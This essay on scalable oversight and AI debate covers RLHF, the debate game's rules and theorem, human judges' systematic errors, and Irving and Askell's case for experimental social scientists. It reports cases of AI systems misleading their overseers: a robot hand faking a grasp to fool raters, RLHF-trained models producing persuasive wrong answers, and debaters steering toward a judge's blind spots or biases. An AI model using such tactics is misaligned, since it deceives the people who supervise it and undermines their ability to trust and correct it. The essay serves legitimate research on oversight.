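# The argument that scalable oversight research needs experimental social scientists

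## Scalable oversight and debate as they stood in 2018

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Most proposed solutions rely on a person to look at what the systems produce and decide what to reward. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued that the field therefore needed researchers trained to run experiments on people. They built their case around debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Debate was less than a year old at the time and was a response to the limits of a simpler method, training AI systems on human ratings.

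### Training on human ratings

Machine learning works best when a computer can calculate the score, as it can in a video game. Most useful tasks have no such score, and writing one by hand is laborious. Human feedback training (often RLHF, for "reinforcement learning from human feedback") uses people's choices instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the version that later work built on. A person watches two clips of an AI system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every moment of a clip a score, adds the scores up, and converts the two totals into a probability:

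P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the totals for the two clips. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the AI system learns the behaviour that earns the highest predicted score. Because the reward model supplies most of the scores, people had to rate less than 1% of the system's behaviour.

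The method worked well on simple physical tasks. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The developers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the backflip by hand, but it produced a clumsier backflip. Later work applied the same method to language models, with raters comparing written answers instead of clips.

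All of this assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues made explicit in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). For example, somebody who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one. Problems arise when the rater cannot tell a good result from one that merely looks good, because the reward model learns what people approve of, which may not be correct.

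The 2017 work already contained a small example, in which the developers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. Designers can make a fix like that only if they have noticed what their raters are missing.

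The training method allowed only for random human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, and such errors average out over many comparisons. But if most raters err in the same direction, the reward model learns the error as though it were a preference, and training then rewards the AI system for causing it.

In 2018 this worry about written answers rested mostly on reasoning about incentives. A direct measurement came in 2024, when Wen, Zhong and colleagues published *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a language model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model that imitated human evaluations, then gave human evaluators three minutes to check each answer against the passage. Training barely improved the answers but made the wrong ones more persuasive. Among questions that the model got wrong both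 before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The evaluators described invented or selectively chosen evidence, and arguments that were consistent but false. Three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and readers without a time limit had supplied the correct answers, so people can catch these errors if they have the time. But the limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the increase.

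### What "scalable oversight" means

The term "scalable oversight" is older than debate, and its meaning has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used it for goals that are impractical to check often. Its example was an office cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. The people in the office know what belongs to them, but the robot cannot ask them about every object.

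*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave the now-usual definition of scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Asking people more often does not help in this case, because they may not know the answer. Researchers still work on both this problem and the shortage of human ratings. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) distinguishes outputs that are too difficult for any human to judge from outputs that arrive too fast for humans to keep up with. Debate mainly addresses the difficulty. Hiring more raters would ease a shortage of ratings but do little about an error that all of the raters overlook.

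The problem remains. Developers still often train models on ratings from people or other AI systems, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### The rules of debate

In May 2018, the OpenAI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. They began by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, and can judge some others without being able to do them, like the backflip. In harder cases, an answer has flaws too subtle for the person to spot. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but the person would then have to decide whether it is real, and the second system's claim may also be flawed. In a debate, the two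 systems keep responding to each other until they reach a question the person can decide.

In its simplest form the game goes like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge, a person, reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
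5. Each debater's only aim is to win, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

The judge has no answer key and follows instructions in ordinary language, for example that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing. Training works much as it does for Go, with the AI system playing repeatedly against a copy of itself and learning what wins. Using copies keeps the two sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Judging every game would take too much human time, so Irving and colleagues expected a model of the judge to decide most of them, just as the reward model stands in for raters. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

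The fifth rule, which makes the game zero-sum, is the most important. The designers have no independent test of honesty, so if both debaters were rewarded whenever both seemed honest, they could settle on the same false story. When only one can win, each has a reason to expose the other. The designers hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth and be ready to defend it.

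Under these rules, debaters choose their own answers, and two well-trained debaters might agree from the start. Experimenters usually tell one debater to argue for a wrong answer instead, because people left to choose might tell the truth out of habit. If an honest debater beats a determined liar, honesty is probably the winning strategy.

### Why a short exchange can be enough

Irving and colleagues illustrated the debate game with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The judge cannot easily assess this answer alone without knowing what else might be better. The other debater, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer and puts him ahead. Alice takes the lead by replying that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no good reply, Bob wins and the answer is Bali.

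A full comparison of the two places would be far longer. It would cover beaches, flights, prices, the weather in each month, the replies to each point, and the replies to those replies. The possible exchanges form a tree that branches at every turn, and the judge reads only one path through it. If each turn allowed only five sensible statements, six turns would allow 15,625 different conversations.

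A single line of argument can be enough because the debaters choose it and both want to win. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, and Bob chose his reply the same way. When both play well, the line of argument they end up on is the best that either could do, so its outcome is evidence about the branches they didn't explore. Irving and Askell sketched one of those branches in 2019, in which Alice objects to the heat instead. Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January, so Bali still wins.

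The closest comparison to debate is the game of Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, and a novice cannot tell a good move from a bad one. But the novice can watch two strong players finish a game and count the score, which gives some evidence about who played well.

Two features of the game follow from this, and both differ from ordinary conversation. First, the debate stops only when the losing side has nothing left that it expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure. The judge may have thought the matter settled after "Bali," having forgotten about the passport, and then settled the other way after the passport came up. Second, a debater may not switch answers. If Alice had responded to "Bali" with "wait, no, Hawaii," she should have lost, because she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice.

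This argument depends on skilled players. If Alice overlooks an important point, the path she takes is weak evidence about the paths she did not take. The argument also depends on a judge who can settle the last disputed point correctly and who will abandon a preference for Alaska or Bali when the debate goes against it. Irving and colleagues supported the general idea with a theorem, but the theorem assumes a judge who has limited time and never makes a mistake.

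### Testing the idea

AI systems in 2018 could not hold a natural-language debate like the holiday example. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, called the language models of the day "insufficient for this task," and early the next year Irving and Askell wrote that real debates in natural language were still well beyond existing systems. The first test therefore used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, which saw nothing else. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the two opponents picked the six pixels, having declared their digits in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, so letting rivals select the evidence helped the judge. But the judge was an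 image classifier, so the test provided no evidence about how people respond to arguments.

Later experiments, with people and with language models, also needed a baseline to compare debate against. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual one, consultancy. The judge sees the same two possible answers as in debate but hears from only one adviser, the consultant. The consultant is randomly assigned an answer to defend, so half of the time the consultant argues for the false one. The judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. In the original version, the consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges in both conditions had the same amount of argument to read.

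Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of human feedback training. In both, a non-expert relies on a single source that knows more and cannot be trusted. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training produces a model that sounds truthful, and a consultant defending a false answer behaves like such a model at its most misleading. The comparison is deliberately harsh, since an ordinary AI assistant may well be right more than half the time. Showing that debate outperforms consultancy therefore does not show that it outperforms the assistants people use. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists consultancy among the set-ups that can induce automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's advice, and notes that other researchers have since criticised consultancy as a benchmark.

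### The question about people

Debate was one of several scalable oversight proposals from 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI system answer those, and the system learns from the answer that the person puts together. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems already trained with human feedback help people evaluate the next, more capable system. Both methods depend on human judgement as much as debate does. But the amplification experiments, like the digit test, involved no people, and a hand-written program split the questions.

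Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Suppose Alice opens a debate with a falsehood that the judge already believes. If Bob's rebuttal rests on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not, Bob loses despite telling the truth. They also worried about debates on subjects the judge has never studied, where each step might be checkable but the judge does not know what most of the words mean. An undecided judge does little harm, but confidently rewarding a lie trains the AI system to lie better.

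OpenAI conceded in its blog post that humans "might simply be poor judges," because they are not smart enough or because they believe what they want to believe. The authors had played a few informal games with colleagues and left proper experiments for later. They called it an empirical question whether people are good enough judges for honesty to win, and in 2018 nobody had the data to answer it.

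## Why the safety guarantee of debate depends on the human judge

In 2018, the strongest argument for debate was a proof by Irving and colleagues that a judge with little time can settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes. Human judges do make mistakes, and a skilled debater may be able to steer them toward a particular one.

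### What the theorem proves

The theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, a question 100 symbols long takes about 10,000 steps. A program that tries every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices needs about 10³⁰ steps, which no computer could finish. Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "practical," and here it represents what a person could check.

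PSPACE is, as far as anyone knows, a much larger class of problems. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is counting the prime numbers below some enormous limit. A program can check the numbers one at a time and remember only the current number and the count so far, so it needs little memory but far too much time to be practical. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns gives the right answer.

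The extra power comes from the alternating moves. A judge working alone can answer only what H can compute. If one debater may show the judge a statement, the judge can also confirm answers that it could not have found, such as the solution to a very large Sudoku. Once there is an opponent, Alice wins only if she has a statement that holds up against every reply Bob could make. Further turns add further layers:

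there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … H(question, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

A computer checking this formula directly might have to try every combination of statements. In a debate, the players do the searching, and the judge runs H once, on the statements they made. Computer scientists already knew that every problem in PSPACE fits this pattern, so the proof takes only a few lines. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1981 paper on alternating Turing machines.

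Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with prime-counting. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second half. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the claim about 13 to 16. Two more splits leave Alice claiming that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number for primality. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the same game takes only 100 splits.

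The method works because if the total count is wrong, the count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Irving and colleagues were less sure that it would work for judgements that combine several kinds of evidence in more complicated ways.

"Optimal play" means that each debater always makes the best possible statement, taking into account every reply the other could make. The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half is wrong to challenge it, and for huge numbers he would have to solve the problem himself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest debater might need exponentially many steps, and presents debate designs that need far fewer. Real debaters will still fall short of optimal play. They may also face obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither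 the judge nor the opposing debater can locate. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal play would also be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument." *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) observes that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists.

### A judge who never errs

Even perfect debaters could not make up for a faulty judge. The theorem avoids this problem by letting the designer choose a judge suited to the task, such as a program that tests primes correctly when the task is counting primes. With a human judge, the designer cannot choose how the judge reasons.

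Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 15 is prime but is right about every other number from 1 to 16, an error rate of about 6%. Alice can now answer "seven," count 15 as the extra prime, and win every time. Bob cannot win by challenging another part of her count, because 15 is the only number she counts wrongly. If Alice instead gives the correct answer, "six," Bob can narrow the debate to 15, where the judge will reject her claim that it is not prime. Because the judge reads only one path, nothing else in the debate can correct a wrong verdict at the end of it.

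Later theory relaxed the assumption only in part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the judge's answers vary at random. But they treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that the debaters and the judge can consult, and they define the right answer by the oracle's responses, so people cannot be systematically wrong in this model. In slides about the same work, they listed bias as a problem for the future, because debaters may take advantage of questions that judges "systematically get wrong."

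### The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues hoped that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They called this their central claim and relied on it to extend debate's safety guarantee from judges that are error-free programs to human judges.

A game built by Irving and colleagues gives an intuitive reason to expect the honest debater to win. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The players can say anything they like, but each may reveal only one pixel. Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog, so he has to explain the green, and he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would continue above or below the spot. Each lie commits Bob to more claims about the picture, and the judge could check any of them with a single pixel. In informal games at OpenAI,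 the honest player tended to win. But a photograph has an unusual number of checkable details, and few judges have strong feelings about whether it shows a cat or a dog.

No proof can establish that honesty wins debates judged by people, because a proof has to start from a description of the judge. Under the same rules, honesty wins with a judge who tests primes correctly and loses with one who thinks 15 is prime. Either result can be proved from its description of the judge, but finding out which description fits people requires observing them.

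The claim can fail even with an unbiased judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debates in which the players take turns revealing true facts. The judge updates correctly on each fact but will hear only a fixed number. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has time to reveal, the true answer wins. If it depends on even one more, the outcome can be as wrong as the scale of answers allows.

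For example, suppose that the right answer is "yes" only if ten facts all hold, that each is as likely as not, and that the honest debater has time to reveal eight. All ten do hold. After hearing eight of them, the judge puts the chance of "yes" at only one in four, and the debater who answered "no" wins by talking about something else. A thoughtful judge might notice that this debater never showed any of the ten facts to be false, even though one false fact would have proved that the answer was "no". The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model is designed to overlook this, because it treats the facts as though nobody had selected them. Whether real people draw conclusions from a debater's silence, which could decide who wins a debate like this one, is a question for psychologists.

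### The 2018 image experiment

The image classifier that judged the handwritten-digit debates was far from perfect. Irving and colleagues had trained it to name a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels, and they kept it unchanged during the debates. The debaters did not need to learn anything about it, because before each move a search program ran 10,000 simulations of how the game might continue and scored them with the real judge.

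The liar could argue for any of the nine wrong digits, and the honest side got credit for an image only if it beat all nine. This makes it reasonable to compare the results with the judge's accuracy at picking one digit out of ten.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins if the liar must name a digit in advance | Honest side wins if any wrong digit counts for the liar |
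|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

With four pixels, most of the improvement came from requiring the liar to commit to one digit. Without that rule, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0% of the time, barely better than the result with random pixels.

The judge's errors were fairly scattered when it saw random pixels, but in the debates, most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not point to the dark gap that rules out an 8. Whatever the cause, the search had found where this judge was easiest to fool. The honest side still won most of the time, but the classifier had two advantages that a person reading arguments lacks. Every pixel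 it saw was genuine, and it had no beliefs for a liar to exploit.

### Average error and worst-case error

Studies of judges usually report average accuracy, which can be badly misleading for debate. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 1% of final questions and gets the same ones wrong every time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so finding one doesn't help locate another. On randomly drawn questions, this judge looks 99% reliable.

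Now let a dishonest debater steer towards any of 100 final questions. The chance that the judge would get all of them right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one is misjudged is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 500 questions to choose from, it is about 99%. Even a short debate can offer choices on this scale. A debater who picks from five sensible statements at each of three turns can already choose among 125 endings.

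The liar can exploit these errors because the judge gets the same questions wrong every time. If the judge instead erred at random, with a fresh 1% chance each time, steering the debate toward particular questions would gain the liar nothing, because the judge would be equally likely to err on all of them. A majority vote of three such judges would also cut the error rate to about 0.03%.

The example is too pessimistic because only the liar steers the debate. Suppose the honest debater first picks one of five directions, and the liar then picks from 100 questions in that direction. The liar can count on finding a misjudged question only if all five directions contain one, which has a probability of 0.63⁵, or about 10%. But with 500 questions in each direction, the probability is about 97%. And in some debates, like the one about primes, the honest debater has no other direction to choose.

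The example also assumes that both debaters know exactly where the judge errs, as the digit debaters in effect did. A liar who cannot tell which of the 100 questions the judge will get wrong can only pick at random, and succeeds 1% of the time. An honest debater with the same uncertainty cannot deliberately avoid the errors either. Training could reduce both debaters' uncertainty, since each verdict provides a little information about the judge.

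A real judge's errors are also unlikely to be independent. Somebody with one false belief about nutrition will probably misjudge many questions that depend on it. When errors cluster this way, more debates contain none, but a dishonest debater who finds one error can guess where to look for others.

The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in a 2025 post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, that even if people rarely err on the questions they normally receive, trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar problem in research done by AI systems, where training pressure would concentrate the mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

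A single wrong verdict during training can also lead to many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues proved that for some problems, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the debaters would make while learning from a perfect judge. By contrast, in ordinary machine learning from partly wrong labels, the best methods eventually make mistakes only about as often as the labels are wrong.

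Average error is still the right measure where no single mistake can do much damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) limits its argument to such settings, where only many bad actions could cause an unacceptable outcome. It concedes that the most dangerous systems will probably not meet this condition.

### What has to be true of human judges

Irving and colleagues expected that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate. Finding out whether people are above that threshold requires several facts that a judge's average score does not provide.

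One thing researchers need to measure is how often people err on the questions that debates end in, which may be very different from the questions in an ordinary study. This requires knowing the right answers, and a commenter on *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* objected that nobody knows them for many of the questions debate is meant for. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers to compare against.

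It also matters whether judges' errors are systematic, and recent evidence suggests that some are. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, either the side accusing the real culprit or the side accusing an innocent suspect used a rhetorical trick, such as heavy jargon, a logical fallacy or sheer length. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), although the effects of individual tricks were too uncertain to confirm. Speaking first also seemed to help, as the first speaker won 63% of the time when right and 59% when wrong. But there were only four stories, and in each story the same side always spoke first, so differences between the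 stories may explain part of this.

Systematic errors are most dangerous if debaters can find them. Liu and colleagues told a language model which trick to use, rather than training debaters to win, and kept only the debates that swayed at least one of six language models standing in for human judges. These debates also swayed people, so a debater might be able to practise on models and use what it learned on humans. The study had no comparison group of unscreened debates, so it is hard to know how much the screening contributed. About 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and they chose that side less often than the other participants did (48% against 63%).

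Researchers can measure people's error rates and biases by showing them arguments prepared in advance. To learn whether debaters can find those errors themselves, researchers need debaters who are trying to win.

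## The 2019 argument for bringing in experimental social scientists

AI systems could not yet hold a realistic debate when Irving and Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in the online journal *Distill* on 19 February 2019, so they proposed that people play the debaters instead. Set out as premises and a conclusion, their argument is:

1. Developers can align AI systems with what people want by asking people questions and training on the answers, but the result depends on how good the answers are.
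2. Only experiments can show how good the answers are and which ways of asking improve them.
3. The AI systems of 2019 were too weak to take part in realistic versions of these experiments.
4. People can play the AI systems' roles.
5. Such experiments require skill in experimental design and knowledge of how people think, and a background in machine learning does not provide enough of either.

Therefore, AI safety research needs social scientists with experience of running experiments on people.

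Irving and Askell did not claim this idea was new. The research organisation Ought already had teams of people standing in for AI systems in a related method.

### Why people's answers may be poor

Bias is only one reason why people give poor answers. In Irving and Askell's example, a person may be unable to judge a medical malpractice case without knowing both medicine and law. Designing the best transit system takes more calculation than anyone can manage. Other answers depend on the community. In a trust game, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to give back. The right amount may be whatever members of that community think a player should give back, so researchers would need to ask about that instead of how much players usually give back.

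Irving and Askell used "the right answer" to mean the one a person would give after unlimited thought, with all the relevant knowledge and without biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell were unsure whether the idea is well defined for real people, so even the standard for judging answers to questions of value is uncertain.

Training on people's answers depends on the quality of those answers. This matters only where developers need people, because if a computer can check an answer, they can train on the check instead. An AI system also does not have to answer everything. When a question depends on a disagreement between people, Irving and Askell thought the system could usually do nothing and wait for more deliberation. Judges can then be weaker overall, provided somebody has found out which questions they judge badly.

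The claim that this takes experiments has held up well. OpenAI noted in its announcement of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people's judgements of how wrong an action is can change depending on whether the question contains the word "morally," an effect that would be hard to predict without testing. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes a neighbouring field where the testing came late. Researchers built tools to explain AI systems' decisions, assuming that explanations help people work with the systems. Later experiments found that explanations can make people rely on the systems too much.

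Theory has not removed the need for measurement either. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, and anyone applying them has to supply both rates for their own case. But experimenters can measure errors only where someone knows the right answer. In a comment under *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving suggested that where no one does, designers might, instead of measuring, assume as many human errors as a debate can tolerate while still producing useful work. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing."

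### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier, which could make the outcome better or worse than training on people's direct answers. If a biased judge is willing to adjust when somebody points out the bias, an honest debater can point it out, and the verdict will be better than the judge's unaided answer. But if the judge likes hearing the bias confirmed, debaters win by confirming it, and training makes them better at doing so.

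This suggests that debate would help judges above a certain threshold of ability and make weaker ones worse. Condorcet's jury theorem describes a similar threshold in voting. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each is right only 45% of the time, that falls to about 16%. The voting threshold of one half follows from arithmetic, but Irving and Askell had no such derivation for debate.

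Irving and Askell called the threshold model "only intuition." They thought it could fail if the region between clear success and clear failure was very large, or if the threshold varied so much between questions that even strong judges fell below it on many of them. In a 2018 talk at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference, Askell had called the idea "speculative." She described the threshold as one of "rationality and goodness," so a judge's motives matter as well as their reasoning.

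Later experiments do not fit a single threshold. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. As a group, the judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate, which is worse than guessing, and 57.6% afterwards. Starting out wrong therefore does not by itself put people below the threshold.

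The researchers also had language models judge the debates, after telling them to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. As the amplifier model predicts, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the same false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers had also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so these differences may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

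*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes AI debaters that learned to persuade a language-model judge, first a normal one and then a weakened one. An extra rebuttal helped more with the weakened judge, raising accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without it. If the weakened judge had been below a sharp threshold of ability, more debate should have made things worse. The weakened judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on, but at about the same rate as the normal judge's.

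### Finding or training "superjudges"

Even if most people can't judge debates well enough, some may be able to. Irving and Askell compared judging with forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. These "superforecasters" owed their success partly to methods they could practise, and they did even better in teams. A similar project might find or train "superjudges." Askell told her audience that a vetted group of this kind should judge debates, not anonymous people on the internet.

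The analogy has two weaknesses. People can eventually check a forecast against events, but developers want to use debate on questions that have no such clear check. Debaters trained against superjudges would also adapt to them, while world events do not adapt to forecasters.

### Seven questions about judges

Irving and Askell listed seven questions for social scientists:

1. How well do people judge debates by default, without training?
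2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without an answer key?
3. Do people who judge well in one subject also judge well in others?
4. Can people learn to judge better, for example through practice, peer review or drawing diagrams of arguments?
5. Which questions do people answer best, and does rewording help? Stating probabilities as frequencies, for instance, may reduce some biases.
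6. Do restrictions on the debaters make judging easier? Calm, factual statements might help, but so might emotional ones.
7. How can people judge better together, whether by voting, talking the question through or reviewing each other's work?

If skill does not carry over between subjects, good scores on questions with known answers are weak evidence about the verdicts that developers need. Irving and Askell noted that expertise often fails to transfer, but thought that the ability to evaluate an argument might transfer better.

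*Cognitive Science*, a later research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on these questions. Its questions include whether training should give more weight to confident raters, and whether giving raters more time to think is worth collecting fewer ratings.

### Nine requirements for a good test

To answer any of these questions, experimenters need something for people to debate. Irving and Askell listed nine features of a good task, the last two optional. They described most of the conflicts in the right-hand column, and the rest follow from their examples.

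| Requirement | Reason | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters know the true answer | They cannot measure success without it | Excludes many disputed questions of value |
| A false answer is plausible | Otherwise honesty wins for uninteresting reasons | Favours hard questions, whose true answers are harder to establish |
| Debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise asking the judge directly is enough | Experts are scarce and may be bad at lying |
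| A complete proof is too long for the debate | Otherwise one debater could simply write it out | Excludes simple bets, a common way to study bias |
| The judge can check some facts | Otherwise the judge can only guess, as with a hidden coin flip | Easy checks make lies less plausible |
| Debaters have no "tells," such as a nervous voice | An AI liar might not have them | Written transcripts hide tells, but stop the judge from asking questions |
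| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Small samples cannot separate many versions of debate | Every other restriction reduces the supply |
| The task involves a known bias (optional) | It shows whether debate corrects the bias or strengthens it | People often disagree about the truth where biases are strong |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | AI systems will face realistic questions | Realistic questions with agreed answers are hard to find in large numbers |

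Researchers can sometimes test debate when they know only part of the correct answer. In an earlier experiment, economists sent about 5,000 résumés in response to job advertisements and randomly varied whether the name sounded White or African American, which changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants an employer ought to hire, but most people agree that the name should not matter. A debate about the same résumés could therefore show whether an argument reduces the bias. However, the judges of a debate would know that they were in an experiment, unlike the original employers.

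### The pilot debates

OpenAI researchers had already tried two kinds of task. One was the single-pixel game about a hidden photograph, for which they built a prototype website that let players mark rectangles on the picture. In one game, the honest player marked a dog's long, floppy ear. The liar marked part of the same ear that looked like a cat's pointed ear. The honest player replied that a cat's head would then extend into an area that was only brick. When the liar claimed that the ear was sticking out from behind the bricks, the honest player marked a rectangle where the edge of the bricks would have to be visible. The rectangle was all one colour, with no edge in it, so the liar resigned.

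Irving and Askell did not trust the honest player's usual success in this game. A judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a human liar would struggle to invent them fast enough, but an AI liar might not. Irving and Askell were wary of running a full version without drawing on what social scientists know about experimental design.

For the other task, computer scientists debated in front of a layperson. The first topic was whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. Roughly, the question is whether random choices ever let a computer efficiently solve a problem that it could not efficiently solve without them. To reduce clues about who was lying, the debaters wrote the transcript with very little input from the layperson. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding,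 so didn't correct it, though doing so would have been easy.

In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability problems, which ask whether any setting of N yes-or-no inputs makes a circuit output "yes." The liar claimed that it takes about N² steps, or 10,000 for 100 inputs. The honest debater answered that the number of steps very probably grows exponentially with N. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false.

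The deciding issue in the debate was an algorithm that the liar described. At each step, it subtracted some amount from one amplitude and added it to another. The honest debater quoted a statement that probabilities must sum to one, and pointed out that in quantum mechanics, probabilities are the squares of amplitudes. For example, amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 are possible because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Moving 0.1 from the first to the second gives 0.7 and 0.7, but 0.49 + 0.49 is only 0.98. A layperson can check this without understanding quantum computers.

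The judge admitted that parts of the discussion were too difficult. But at one point the judge told the liar that someone with a compelling argument would have offered something stronger. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model cannot draw this kind of conclusion from missing evidence.

Everyone who judged the quantum debate, including several people who saw only the finished transcript, identified the honest debater. But this was one debate, and Irving and Askell presented the transcript as an illustration rather than as data. Askell said that people in these early trials seemed to update in the right direction, but that there was not enough data to be sure.

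### Reasons for optimism and the problem of optimal debaters

Irving and Askell thought that studying judges might be easier than most social science. Psychologists usually want to understand everyday behaviour, so an artificial laboratory is a drawback, but AI developers can change the conditions. They can train judges, stop using those who judge badly, and give up on questions that people cannot judge. The experiments could also help without identifying the best method, by showing that one set of rules is reliably better than another or by narrowing the options before AI systems are ready for testing. A failure would be useful too, because it would leave time to switch methods or to slow down dangerous development.

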